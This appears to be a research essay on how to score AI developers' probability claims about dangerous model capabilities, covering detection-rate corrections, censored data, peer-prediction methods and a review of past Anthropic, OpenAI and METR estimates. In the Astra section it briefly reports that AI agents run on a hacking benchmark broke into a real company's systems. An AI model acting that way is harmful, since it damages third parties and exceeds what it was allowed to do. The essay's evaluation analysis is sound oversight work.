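The Brier score needs a similar correction. If d is the detection rate of all the later testing together, an unconfirmed claim scores p² and a confirmed one scores p² + (1 − 2p)/d. For the 30% claims, these scores are 0.09 and 0.757. With 82% of claims unconfirmed and 18% confirmed, the average is 0.21, the same score the evaluator would get if every answer were known. A small record is still very noisy. About one time in seven, none of the ten abilities would be confirmed, and dividing zero by the 60% detection rate would still give zero.

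The correction is only as accurate as the scorers' estimate of d. If testing finds 60% of abilities but the scorers believe it finds 90%, the evaluator's best answer falls to 20%. If they believe it finds 30%, the best answer rises to 60%.

The probability used to score an unconfirmed claim has to come from somewhere other than the evaluator's own forecast, because otherwise an evaluator can get a better score by stating a number that is too low. If an ability has a prior of 30% and tests detect it 60% of the time when it is present, Bayes' theorem gives it a 14.6% chance of being present after tests fail to find it. An evaluator who forecast 30% would therefore have each unconfirmed claim scored as 14.6% true and 85.4% false. Across ten such claims, the totals balance, since 1.8 expected confirmations plus 14.6% of the remaining 8.2 claims make three. But a lower forecast also reduces the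 share of each unconfirmed claim counted as true. An evaluator who said 3% would receive an average penalty of 0.180, compared with 0.210 for one who said 30%, although 30% is right. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) found similar reversals in medical forecasting when the weights in a score depended on the forecast under test.

### When nobody knows the detection rate

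Testing would confirm 18% of the abilities if the models had 18% of them and testing found them all. It would also confirm 18% if the models had 30% and testing found 60% of those, or if they had 90% and testing found 20% of those. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that no amount of data of this kind can separate a low base rate from a low detection rate without a further assumption.

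Even if absence is never confirmed, confirmed capabilities can show two things about an evaluator's probabilities. First, enough confirmations can show that the probabilities were too low, although a lack of confirmations cannot show that they were too high. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that hide, so they treat the share of sites where they have seen a species as a lower bound on the share where it lives, as *When Is a Species Declining?* does for British reptiles. This catches underestimates, the more dangerous error, but an evaluator could say 90% about everything without ever being refuted. Second, if testing is equally good at finding every capability, confirmations can show whether the evaluator ranks claims correctly. If the 50% claims are confirmed five times as often as the 10% claims, the evaluator can tell more likely capabilities from less likely ones, whatever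 the detection rate.

Repeated searches can be used to estimate how many capabilities are present, including those a search missed. *Unraveling fine-scale habitat use for secretive species* estimated both how many sites had toads and how often surveyors missed them, using several visits to the same sites. For AI, two teams could independently test the same hundred claims. If thirty of the claimed abilities are present and each team finds 60% of them, each team reports 18, and the second team finds about 11 of the first team's 18. Since 11 is about 60% of 18, each team's detection rate is estimated at 60%, and dividing 18 by 0.6 gives thirty.

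The estimate is too low if some abilities are hard for both teams to find. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of fifteen easy abilities and a 30% chance of finding each of fifteen hard ones. Each team still reports 18 on average, but they now agree on only 13.5. The detection rate therefore appears to be 75% and the number of abilities 24, six fewer than the actual thirty. An ability that neither team's methods could reveal would not be counted at all.

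Researchers can also avoid the problem by mixing in claims they already know to be true or false. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, for example, researchers could have scored a probability for each model with an ordinary Brier score. This is a fair test of how honestly and carefully an evaluator assigns numbers. It is weaker evidence about natural cases, for the same reasons that detection rates from locked models are hard to transfer.

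### Claims with a deadline

The claim "somebody will publicly demonstrate this ability by 1 December 2027, spending no more than $200,000" can always be scored, because it is false if the date passes without such a demonstration.

However, the claim is now partly about other people's plans. If there is a 20% chance that anyone will spend the money and a 50% chance of success if they do, the right probability is 10%. A reader who takes that 10% as a statement about the model will be far too reassured. A developer can also lower the probability further by refusing outsiders access.

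One can instead score the claim only if someone makes a serious attempt to elicit the ability, and cancel it otherwise. The right probability is then 50% only if people choose their targets at random, which they don't. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 30% chance of having some ability. If the model has it, early hints will probably attract attention, and there is an 80% chance that a team makes a serious attempt. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. Assuming that a serious attempt always succeeds when the ability is there, the tester should give the conditional claim 63%, more than double the 30% for the ability itself. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. A forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose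 one when many people are dying.

A lottery removes this link. A funder could collect 200 claims, each with its budget, and draw twenty at random for a full attempt. At $200,000 each, the attempts would cost $4 million. Evaluators would have to state their probabilities before the draw, which would give them a reason to be honest about all 200 claims. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) notes that a proper score stays proper when it is applied with a fixed probability. The results would still show only what a $200,000 attempt can find, which is what a well-specified claim is about.

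### Worrying models and moving thresholds

Without a lottery, teams tend to retest only the models that look worrying, which can hide the most important mistakes. The models had 35% of the abilities that Tester B rated 10% likely. If later testing of those claims is light and finds only 20% of the abilities that are present, it will confirm 7% of the claims, and B will look slightly too cautious. Heavy testing of B's 80% claims might find 80% of the abilities that are present, which would confirm 72% of those claims. B's record would then look nearly calibrated at both levels.

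Dividing both groups by one average detection rate would not fix this. Bekker and Davis describe the equivalent bias in medicine, where a patient's chance of seeing a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are. They say the bias can be corrected if one knows how the chance of detection varies from case to case. The funder can know part of that chance by giving every claim some chance in the lottery, even if the worrying ones get a larger chance. If one reassuring claim in ten gets a full attempt, each of those attempts counts ten times in the score. Weighting cannot correct for claims that had no chance of being selected, including those left out because nobody saw a reason to test further.

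A developer may also change its threshold before anyone has settled the claim. Anthropic did this with its threshold for automated research between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and a result under the new definition is little help in scoring a probability given under the old one. The fairest rule is to settle each claim by the wording in force when the evaluator made it, which requires keeping the old tests and grading instructions.

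Cancelling claims may bias a developer's record. Suppose a developer gives twenty claims a probability of 10% each, and four would prove true. If it rewrites the thresholds for three of those four as models approach them, and cancels the claims, its record shows one true claim in seventeen, or 6%. Scorers should at least report the range, which runs from 5% if the three cancelled claims are counted as false to 20% if they are counted as true. With a range that wide, the record can't show whether 10% was right. This can happen without bad faith, because developers have little reason to revise a threshold until a model is near it.

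### Claims that are still open

Waiting for every deadline to pass would waste a good deal of information. Medical researchers often end a study while some patients are still alive, and they developed survival analysis to use what they know about those patients. They call a case censored when they stop watching before the event happens and so do not know when it will.

For AI claims, the event is a demonstration of the ability, and the evaluator states a probability for each date. Suppose one evaluator gives a demonstration a 25% chance within twelve months, including 15% for the second half of the year, and another gives it 50%, including 30% for the second half. If no one has demonstrated the ability after twelve months, the censored version of the logarithmic score gives each evaluator a penalty of −ln of the probability they assigned to that outcome, which is 0.29 for the first and 0.69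 for the second. If a team demonstrates the ability in month nine, the penalties are −ln 0.15 = 1.90 and −ln 0.30 = 1.20. Each evaluator therefore has a score from the start, and it can be updated over time.

The Brier score needs weights instead. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives each of 200 claims a 25% chance of demonstration within a year. Teams demonstrate 20 of the abilities in the first six months. Then half of the other 180 claims drop out at random, perhaps because developers withdraw the models. Of the 90 that remain, teams demonstrate 15 in the next six months and leave 75 open.

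Treating the dropouts as failures gives 35 demonstrations in 200 claims, or 17.5%. Ignoring them gives 35 in 110, or 32%. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) sets out a weighted method, which divides each case by the chance that it would still be under observation at that point. The 20 early demonstrations count once, because nothing had dropped out yet, and the 15 late ones and 75 open claims count twice. That makes 50 demonstrations in 200 claims, or 25%, which is correct.

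This works only if claims drop out for reasons unrelated to how soon a demonstration would have come. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores are proper if this holds among cases with the same known features and the scorer uses the correct probability of dropping out for each kind of case. Otherwise the scores can mislead. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) reports that the usual weighted scores are generally improper when dropping out depends on features of the case, and that a wrong forecast can then score better than the true one.

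Claims about AI models will often break the condition. A developer may withdraw a model because it looks dangerous, and testers may abandon one because it looks weak. Even a fixed closing date can break the condition, since testers have had less time with newer models, which also tend to gain more from larger budgets. Scorers could correct for the closing date by calculating separate weights for each generation of models, but they can't correct for a developer's private reasons for withdrawing a model.

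Jonkers and colleagues also show that such scores can recover the truth only for the period that somebody has observed. If no one has followed a claim for more than two years, the scores cannot be used to evaluate a forecast for year three. Even within the observed period, they measure only how well a forecast predicts demonstrations. An ability that nobody will ever demonstrate looks the same in these data as one that does not exist. Survival methods therefore make better use of claims with deadlines, but those claims are still about demonstrations rather than about what a model has.

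### Scoring against other people's judgement

When no one has confirmed whether a model has a capability, scorers can compare an evaluator's probability with other people's judgments. They might ask an expert panel, two years later, to use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the model had the capability. If the panel says 40%, scorers would compare the evaluator's probability with 40%. The wait helps because the panel can draw on many failed attempts to elicit the capability and on what people later found in similar models.

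The choice of panel may matter a great deal. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, compared two panels of security experts who had estimated the chance that an attacker helped by an AI model would succeed in developing malware. The panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, so an evaluator who matched one perfectly would have scored badly against the other.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Karger and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two groups that do not communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict that median is to work out the truth.

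In their main test, 1,284 people answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases, whose answers would be known within a month. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They did not score a third group. On the main measure, the people predicting the panel did as well as those predicting the outcomes, and both did better than the third group. On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the outcomes.

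This is good evidence that rewarding people for matching experts makes them try harder, but weaker evidence that such a reward works for scoring claims that never resolve. Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting a much better panel, which was competing to predict real outcomes. Two groups of AI evaluators who could only predict each other would have no such link to real outcomes. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters largely agreed on the effects of pandemic policies, but their estimates can't be checked because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy.

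Evaluators can also agree because they share an error. If everyone on the other team believes that a model has a 5% chance of some ability, an evaluator who correctly thinks 30% earns the best score by saying 5%. Private evidence makes this worse. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of fifty team members has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that everyone misses it. That works for an article in an obscure language, but a tester who has seen an alarming result under a confidentiality agreement knows that the other team probably hasn't, so the method would reward that tester for leaving the result out of their estimate.

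Peer prediction, an older family of methods, uses each person's report to predict another's. Suppose two testers examine the same model and each reports whether it seemed dangerous. Using assumptions about how often models are dangerous and how often testers notice, the scorer turns the first report into a probability for the second and applies a proper score to that probability. A tester then does best by being honest if the other tester is honest. But if the other tester always says "safe", always saying "safe" is often the best strategy too. Lehmann reports that in a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, players of a simple repeated version soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful.

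In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict everyone else's. Answers score higher if they prove more common than the group predicted. The scorer doesn't have to make those assumptions, but people can still raise their scores by coordinating on dishonest answers. Most experiments on the method only told participants that honesty would earn them the most, so they tested the effect of that assurance. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence does not yet justify using them in policy or business, and that proper scoring against the truth is better when the truth is available.

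Combining the two methods would be sensible. Evaluators could predict one another's estimates on all 200 claims and be scored against real results on the twenty that the lottery picks. The real results would show whether the group's probabilities were too low overall, which comparing evaluators with one another cannot do.

### How many claims it takes

Suppose that a developer gives a set of claims 5% each, and an outsider suspects that the true figure is 15%. Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real error. The standard formula for the number of independent claims is

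n = [(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.05)]² ≈ 53

With 50 claims, the outsider could raise the alarm if six or more prove true. Five would not be enough, although that is twice the number expected. A calibrated developer would trigger the alarm 3.8% of the time, and one whose claims each actually had a 15% chance of being true would trigger it 78% of the time.

One-sided resolution raises the number of claims needed. If later testing finds 60% of the abilities that are present, the outsider has to tell a confirmation rate of 9% from one of 3%, which takes about 92 claims. Smaller probabilities require even more. Telling 3% from 1%, the two sides of the 2% break-even point in the safeguards example, takes nearly 300 claims even if the true answer to every claim becomes known. Forecasting tournaments are unlikely to supply these claims. The instructions for screening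 tournament questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) rule out questions whose answers are almost certainly true or false. That rule is good for identifying the best forecasters, but it excludes many of the claims on which safeguards depend.

All these figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims about the same model are correlated. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims about each model and r is the correlation between them. With ten claims about each of five models and a correlation of 0.3, the 50 claims are equivalent to about 14 independent ones. At the same correlation and ten claims per model, matching 50 independent claims would take 185 claims, or 18 to 19 models.

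If all 50 claims concern a single model, they provide only as much information as about three independent claims, and adding a thousand more would not raise that to four. An outsider would learn far more about a developer's calibration from one claim about each of 50 models, though even these would provide some of the same information if the same team had tested every model with the same tools.

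## Have developers' and evaluators' past estimates held up?

No developer has published close to fifty percentage estimates of what its finished models can do. The clearest are three that Anthropic gave for Claude 3 Opus in May 2024. The rest of the record is mostly decisions to treat a model as dangerous because testers couldn't rule out that it was, and the error ranges that METR puts around its measurements.

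### Three percentages for Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus against warning lines called "yellow lines", set low enough that a model below them should also be well below the "red lines" at which its policy required stronger safeguards. After the tests, its teams informally estimated the chance that the model would cross a yellow line with three more months of work on elicitation but no more pretraining (the long first stage of training). They estimated 30% for autonomy (the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help), 30% for at least one of the lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks.

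These claims name a model, a period and a test, which is more than most later system cards do. But Anthropic added that it was revising the lines and would probably change them in its next policy update.

In a public discussion of the report, a reader asked how high the percentage would have to be before Anthropic treated a line as already crossed, since someone who stole the weights could do the three months of work themselves. A participant in the estimates replied that people might be reading too much confidence into the 30%. The participant's own figure partly reflected uncertainty about which lines Anthropic would write for the next round, but colleagues might have been thinking of the existing lines. If half the staff thought there was a 20% chance of crossing the existing lines, and the other half thought there was a 40% chance of crossing the unwritten ones, the average would be 30%,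 which nobody had estimated for either set. The participant also mentioned having had enough calibration training to avoid very low probabilities, so the 5% for cyber may partly reflect that habit.

The participant argued against tying a pause to the estimates, saying that yellow lines already gave early warning of red lines, and that red lines left a margin of a sixfold increase in effective training computation before any real danger. A pause would interrupt other projects and move people around. The estimates were meant to guide research, since a high estimate would be a reason to make harder tests or do more work on elicitation. Tying a pause to the estimates could also distort them.

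The point about distortion is sound, because if an estimate of 30% stops work and 25% does not, people will find reasons to say 25%. The safety margin is less reassuring, because the UK AI Security Institute estimates that common elicitation techniques produce gains equivalent to multiplying training computation by five to twenty. A single good technique could therefore use up a sixfold margin.

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a practice of re-testing its most capable model every three months. Claude 3 Opus would have been due for a re-test in about August 2024, but in June Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No re-test of Claude 3 Opus against the 2024 lines appears to be public.

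Anthropic's autonomy threshold has also changed. *My reading of Anthropic’s ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted* describes a threshold that a model reached if it could do half of a set of tasks, with a task counted as done if at least 10% of attempts succeeded. The post accused Anthropic of quietly downgrading a binding threshold to a warning, though its author later added a correction. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee said that the difference was only in terminology and that the company had since updated the autonomy tests.

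Even the original test would have been a poor check of the claim, because it had only five tasks. A model that could do 60% of all such tasks would complete fewer than three of the five about a third of the time.

The table shows the score each percentage would get if Anthropic ran the re-test now, using the original lines and only the methods available by August 2024. Lower scores are better.

| Line | Probability stated | Brier score if crossed | Brier score if not | Logarithmic score if crossed | Logarithmic score if not |
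|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Cyber | 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |

The average Brier score would be 0.06 if the model crossed none of the lines and 0.63 if it crossed all three. Neither result would be strong evidence about the teams' calibration. If their percentages were exactly right and the three outcomes were independent, there would be a 47% chance of no crossings. Under a rival forecast of 10%, 10% and 2%, that chance would be 79%, which is only 1.7 times as likely.

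### Models that developers could not clear

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still described the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It could not clearly rule out that the model was over the threshold, but it had not determined that it was. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3.

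Anthropic does not seem to have determined since then whether Opus 4 passed the capability threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's 2026 policy announcement, reports that capability thresholds turned out "far more ambiguous than anticipated". Models now have enough biological knowledge to pass the readily available tests, but passing them is not enough to make a strong public case that the risk is high. The same difficulty arose with a public forecasting question about which threshold an Anthropic model would pass first. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, one person following the question asked whether that resolved it. Another thought it did not yet, because the company had not said the model had passed the threshold.

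OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and other software by itself. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it met the threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* still described the new model and other recent ones as "treated as High capability" in biology. The precaution had become routine, but OpenAI had not established in that time that the models had the capability.

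In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from ruling out that its coding models had reached its High capability threshold to being unable to rule it out in about eleven weeks. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* judged that the model did not reach High, but predicted that models would soon do so. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* made the same judgement about the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

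The November prediction was about later models, and it was right only if a precautionary rating counts as crossing the threshold. The two rule-out claims were about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, so GPT-5.3-Codex's rating is hardly evidence against them. Testing those claims would require re-evaluating the two earlier models with better methods.

On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). Someone recording forecasts could reasonably enter Altman's statement as close to 100% and the system card's phrase "cannot rule out" as perhaps 20%. If the model lacked the capability, the first forecast would have a Brier score of almost 1 and the second 0.04.

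### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra is the only one of these models on which the developer later reached a firm verdict. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cyber ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. A model is at Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

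On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

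The strongest evidence came from experts who set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. These attacks demonstrated something close to the ability in the threshold's definition, so they are much stronger evidence than a high test score. How many systems count as "many" is still a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating when the company released the model on 3 September.

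However, Astra was still in development when OpenAI made its August statement. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after an earlier security incident, then continued on a smaller scale, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. It said the runs it had held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so they may not have affected the released one. But it also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it does not say whether the version it cleared for release had the same weights as the one it tested in early August. Refusal training would not explain a rise in hacking ability, but other training might. The testers therefore probably confirmed a suspicion about an existing ability, but the case is not a clean example of a claim about a fixed model.

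The security incident is also some evidence that OpenAI set its earlier ratings too low. AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a hacking test, broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, was not involved, so the agents must have used a model that OpenAI had rated lower or had not rated. In its August announcement, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the earlier models it had assessed as High rather than Critical. The break-in would show that one of these ratings was too low only if the target was well defended, the method was new and the agents had worked out the attack themselves from a general goal.

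### Why a precautionary rating is not a forecast

A forecast should match how often the claim proves true, but a precautionary rating depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth having whenever the credence exceeded 2%. A developer with a well-calibrated credence of 5% for each of twenty models should therefore add safeguards to all twenty, although only one is likely to have the capability. Someone who scored those ratings as predictions would count about nineteen errors, even though all twenty decisions were right.

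Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex may all have had the ability their developers worried about. Even if all three lacked it, the precautions could still have been sensible. It would therefore be a mistake to count the four cases as one success and three failures.

OpenAI's August statement cannot be scored against Astra's outcome either, because "cannot rule out" does not specify a probability. Given the later verdict, the statement's Brier score would be 0.64 if the phrase meant 20% and 0.09 if it meant 70%. A guess of 50% would score 0.25, and lower scores are better.

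Developers could make these decisions checkable by stating the probability at which they start taking precautions. Suppose OpenAI said that it treats a model as High whenever it thinks the probability that the model has the capability is above 10%. Then, over many models, more than 10% of those it treated as High should turn out to have the capability, and fewer than 10% of the rest should.

### METR's error ranges

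METR's intervals are easier to check because they are numerical. A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This describes a success rate rather than a credence, but METR gives each estimate a 95% interval. To calculate the interval, it repeatedly draws random samples from its existing tasks and attempts, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and reports the middle 95% of the results.

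METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software. The table compares the old and new estimates in minutes. For seven of the models, METR published the old intervals alongside the new estimates. The old figures for the other seven come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reproduces METR's earlier data. The new estimates for those seven are rounded to whole minutes.

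| Model | Old estimate | Old 95% interval | New estimate | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 2.5–10.3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 4.0–16.1 | 3.6 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 2.9–12.9 | 4 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.6 | 3.2–12.2 | 3 | Too close to tell |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 4.2–18.0 | 6 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.7 | 9.5–34.4 | 11 | Yes |
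| o1-preview | 22.2 | 11.6–40.8 | 19 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.6 | 14.0–59.1 | 20 | Yes |
| o1 | 39.2 | 17.6–84.4 | 38 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28–94 | 60 | Yes |
| o3 | 94 | 48–165 | 121 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44–144 | 101 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 | 214 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110–1,268 | 320 | Yes |

Twelve of the 14 new estimates fall inside the old intervals and one falls outside. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo could be on either side of its lower limit, depending on rounding. These results are consistent with good calibration, but the test was easy because the two sets of tasks overlap heavily. METR kept 155 of its original 170 tasks, revised 53 of those, and added 73 new ones. METR notes that its intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks.

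The effect of the overlap can be roughly calculated by treating each estimate as a simple average over independent tasks. If the sets of 170 and 228 tasks were separate, about two of the 14 new estimates would fall outside the old intervals by chance, because both the old and new estimates contain error. With the overlap, the expected number falls to about 0.5 if the 53 revised tasks count as new, or about 0.02 if they count as unchanged. One or two misses would therefore be unremarkable with new tasks but surprising if most of the tasks were effectively the same.

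The estimates for all nine older models, up to o1, went down, and those for all five newer models went up. Independent random errors would be very unlikely to produce this split by date. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A change in the tasks affects many models together, so the table contains much less information than 14 separate checks would.

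The comparison also doesn't test whether METR had drawn out each model's full ability. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and both GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old set-up. Those differences are small compared with the intervals. But METR was comparing two ordinary set-ups. A team that spent months improving one of them might raise a model's horizon further, and the intervals were not meant to cover that kind of gain.

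### What the intervals leave out

In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors warned that people overstate the precision of the estimates. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

Wide intervals reflect the shortage of long tasks. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon*, a discussion of the same result, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models made their progress in 2025. METR later doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more to 31, but had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

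Resampling tasks cannot reveal a mistake in the method, because every resample repeats it. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March it found that its software had flattened the curve relating task length to success, and the estimate fell to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence by a member of METR's staff, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected estimate. The old estimate is well inside that range, so the mistake made little difference.

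METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then looked for other weaknesses. In one check, the analyst changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, so a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve too flat, which overestimates the horizon of a model that can already do most of the long tasks.

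Errors in the task lengths can exaggerate the horizon as well. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR is therefore likely to have overestimated the length of the longest tasks in the set. Correcting for this by adding more error and extrapolating backwards lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation some of them require.

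METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the interval. That is true of each change by itself, but most of them lower the estimates for recent models, and the reductions add up. With both the correction for task lengths and the exclusion of public tasks, the horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly at the lower limit. With two other plausible curves it is 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes, slightly below the limit. These figures suggest that the lower limit should be lower, but they don't show that 12 hours is wrong, because the correction for task lengths is itself very uncertain.

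Estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time are even less settled. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a version of item response theory in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, because a random task of a given length may be much harder than average, and such tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about five.

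A statistician who works with METR replied with a similar statistical model, whose 80% horizons for the leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ partly because the statistician included tasks whose length METR had only estimated, so errors in the lengths looked like real differences in difficulty. The statistician later withdrew one objection to METR's method but not the finding. Two careful analyses of nearly the same data can differ by a factor of more than ten, far more than most readers would guess from a published interval. The 80% horizons are therefore only a very rough guide to what a model can do reliably.

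METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR added the warning in May 2026, along with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

### The record so far

The table lists the main claims. "No" in the last column means that the claim had no stated probability or that nobody has settled it.

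| Claim | Date | Form | Later evidence | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three more months of elicitation would take Claude 3 Opus over a warning line | May 2024 | 30%, 30% and 5% | No public re-test; the autonomy test changed | Not without a re-test against the original lines |
| Claude Opus 4 may need ASL-3 safeguards | May 2025 | "Cannot rule out" | No later verdict from Anthropic | No |
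| Claude Opus 4 does not need ASL-4 | May 2025 | Rule-out claim | No public demonstration against it | No |
| ChatGPT agent may be High in biology | July 2025 | Precautionary rating | OpenAI was still using "treated as" for later models in 2026 | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex are below High in cyber | From November 2025 | Rule-out claims | OpenAI could not clear their successor, a different model | No |
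| GPT-5.3-Codex may be High in cyber | February 2026 | Precautionary rating | Altman said it "hits" High; no published proof | No |
| Astra may be Critical in cyber | August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI judged it Critical 25 days later, after more training | No, because there was no number |
| Time horizons of 14 models | March to December 2025 | 95% intervals | 12 new estimates inside, one outside, one unclear | Yes, though the tasks overlap |

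Only METR's intervals can be scored, and they concern measured performance on software tasks. For dangerous abilities, there is no public example of a developer stating a probability and someone later determining, using the same weights, whether the model had the ability. We therefore can't tell from the public record whether developers' judgements about these abilities are well or badly calibrated.

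### Who pays for a high estimate

A developer's incentives are a poor substitute for a track record when judging its estimates. The developer decides how dangerous its own model is, then bears much of the burden if it judges the danger to be high. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risks.

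A developer can report its estimate honestly and still require too high a probability before it adds safeguards. In the earlier example, safeguards cost one unit and prevented a loss of fifty. But most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would be people outside the company. If the developer bore only five of the fifty units, safeguards would be worth their cost to it only if it put the probability above 20%, rather than 2%. A company that thought there was a 10% chance that its model had the ability would then have a financial reason to skip the safeguards and to describe 10% as "low".

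In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic argues in its policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add protections while less careful developers did not. That may be right, but the change also means that a high estimate now has less serious consequences for Anthropic. Its staff therefore have less reason to understate their estimates, but the public has less assurance that Anthropic will act on a high one.

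Anthropic and OpenAI announced the precautions for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex when they released the products, with the safeguards already in place. OpenAI rated Astra Critical two days before release, once it considered its protections good enough. The companies may have foreseen the thresholds and prepared for them, as OpenAI's November 2025 warning suggests, or they may have been slow to conclude that the models had reached the thresholds because the safeguards weren't ready. Dated internal probabilities would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither company has published any for these models.

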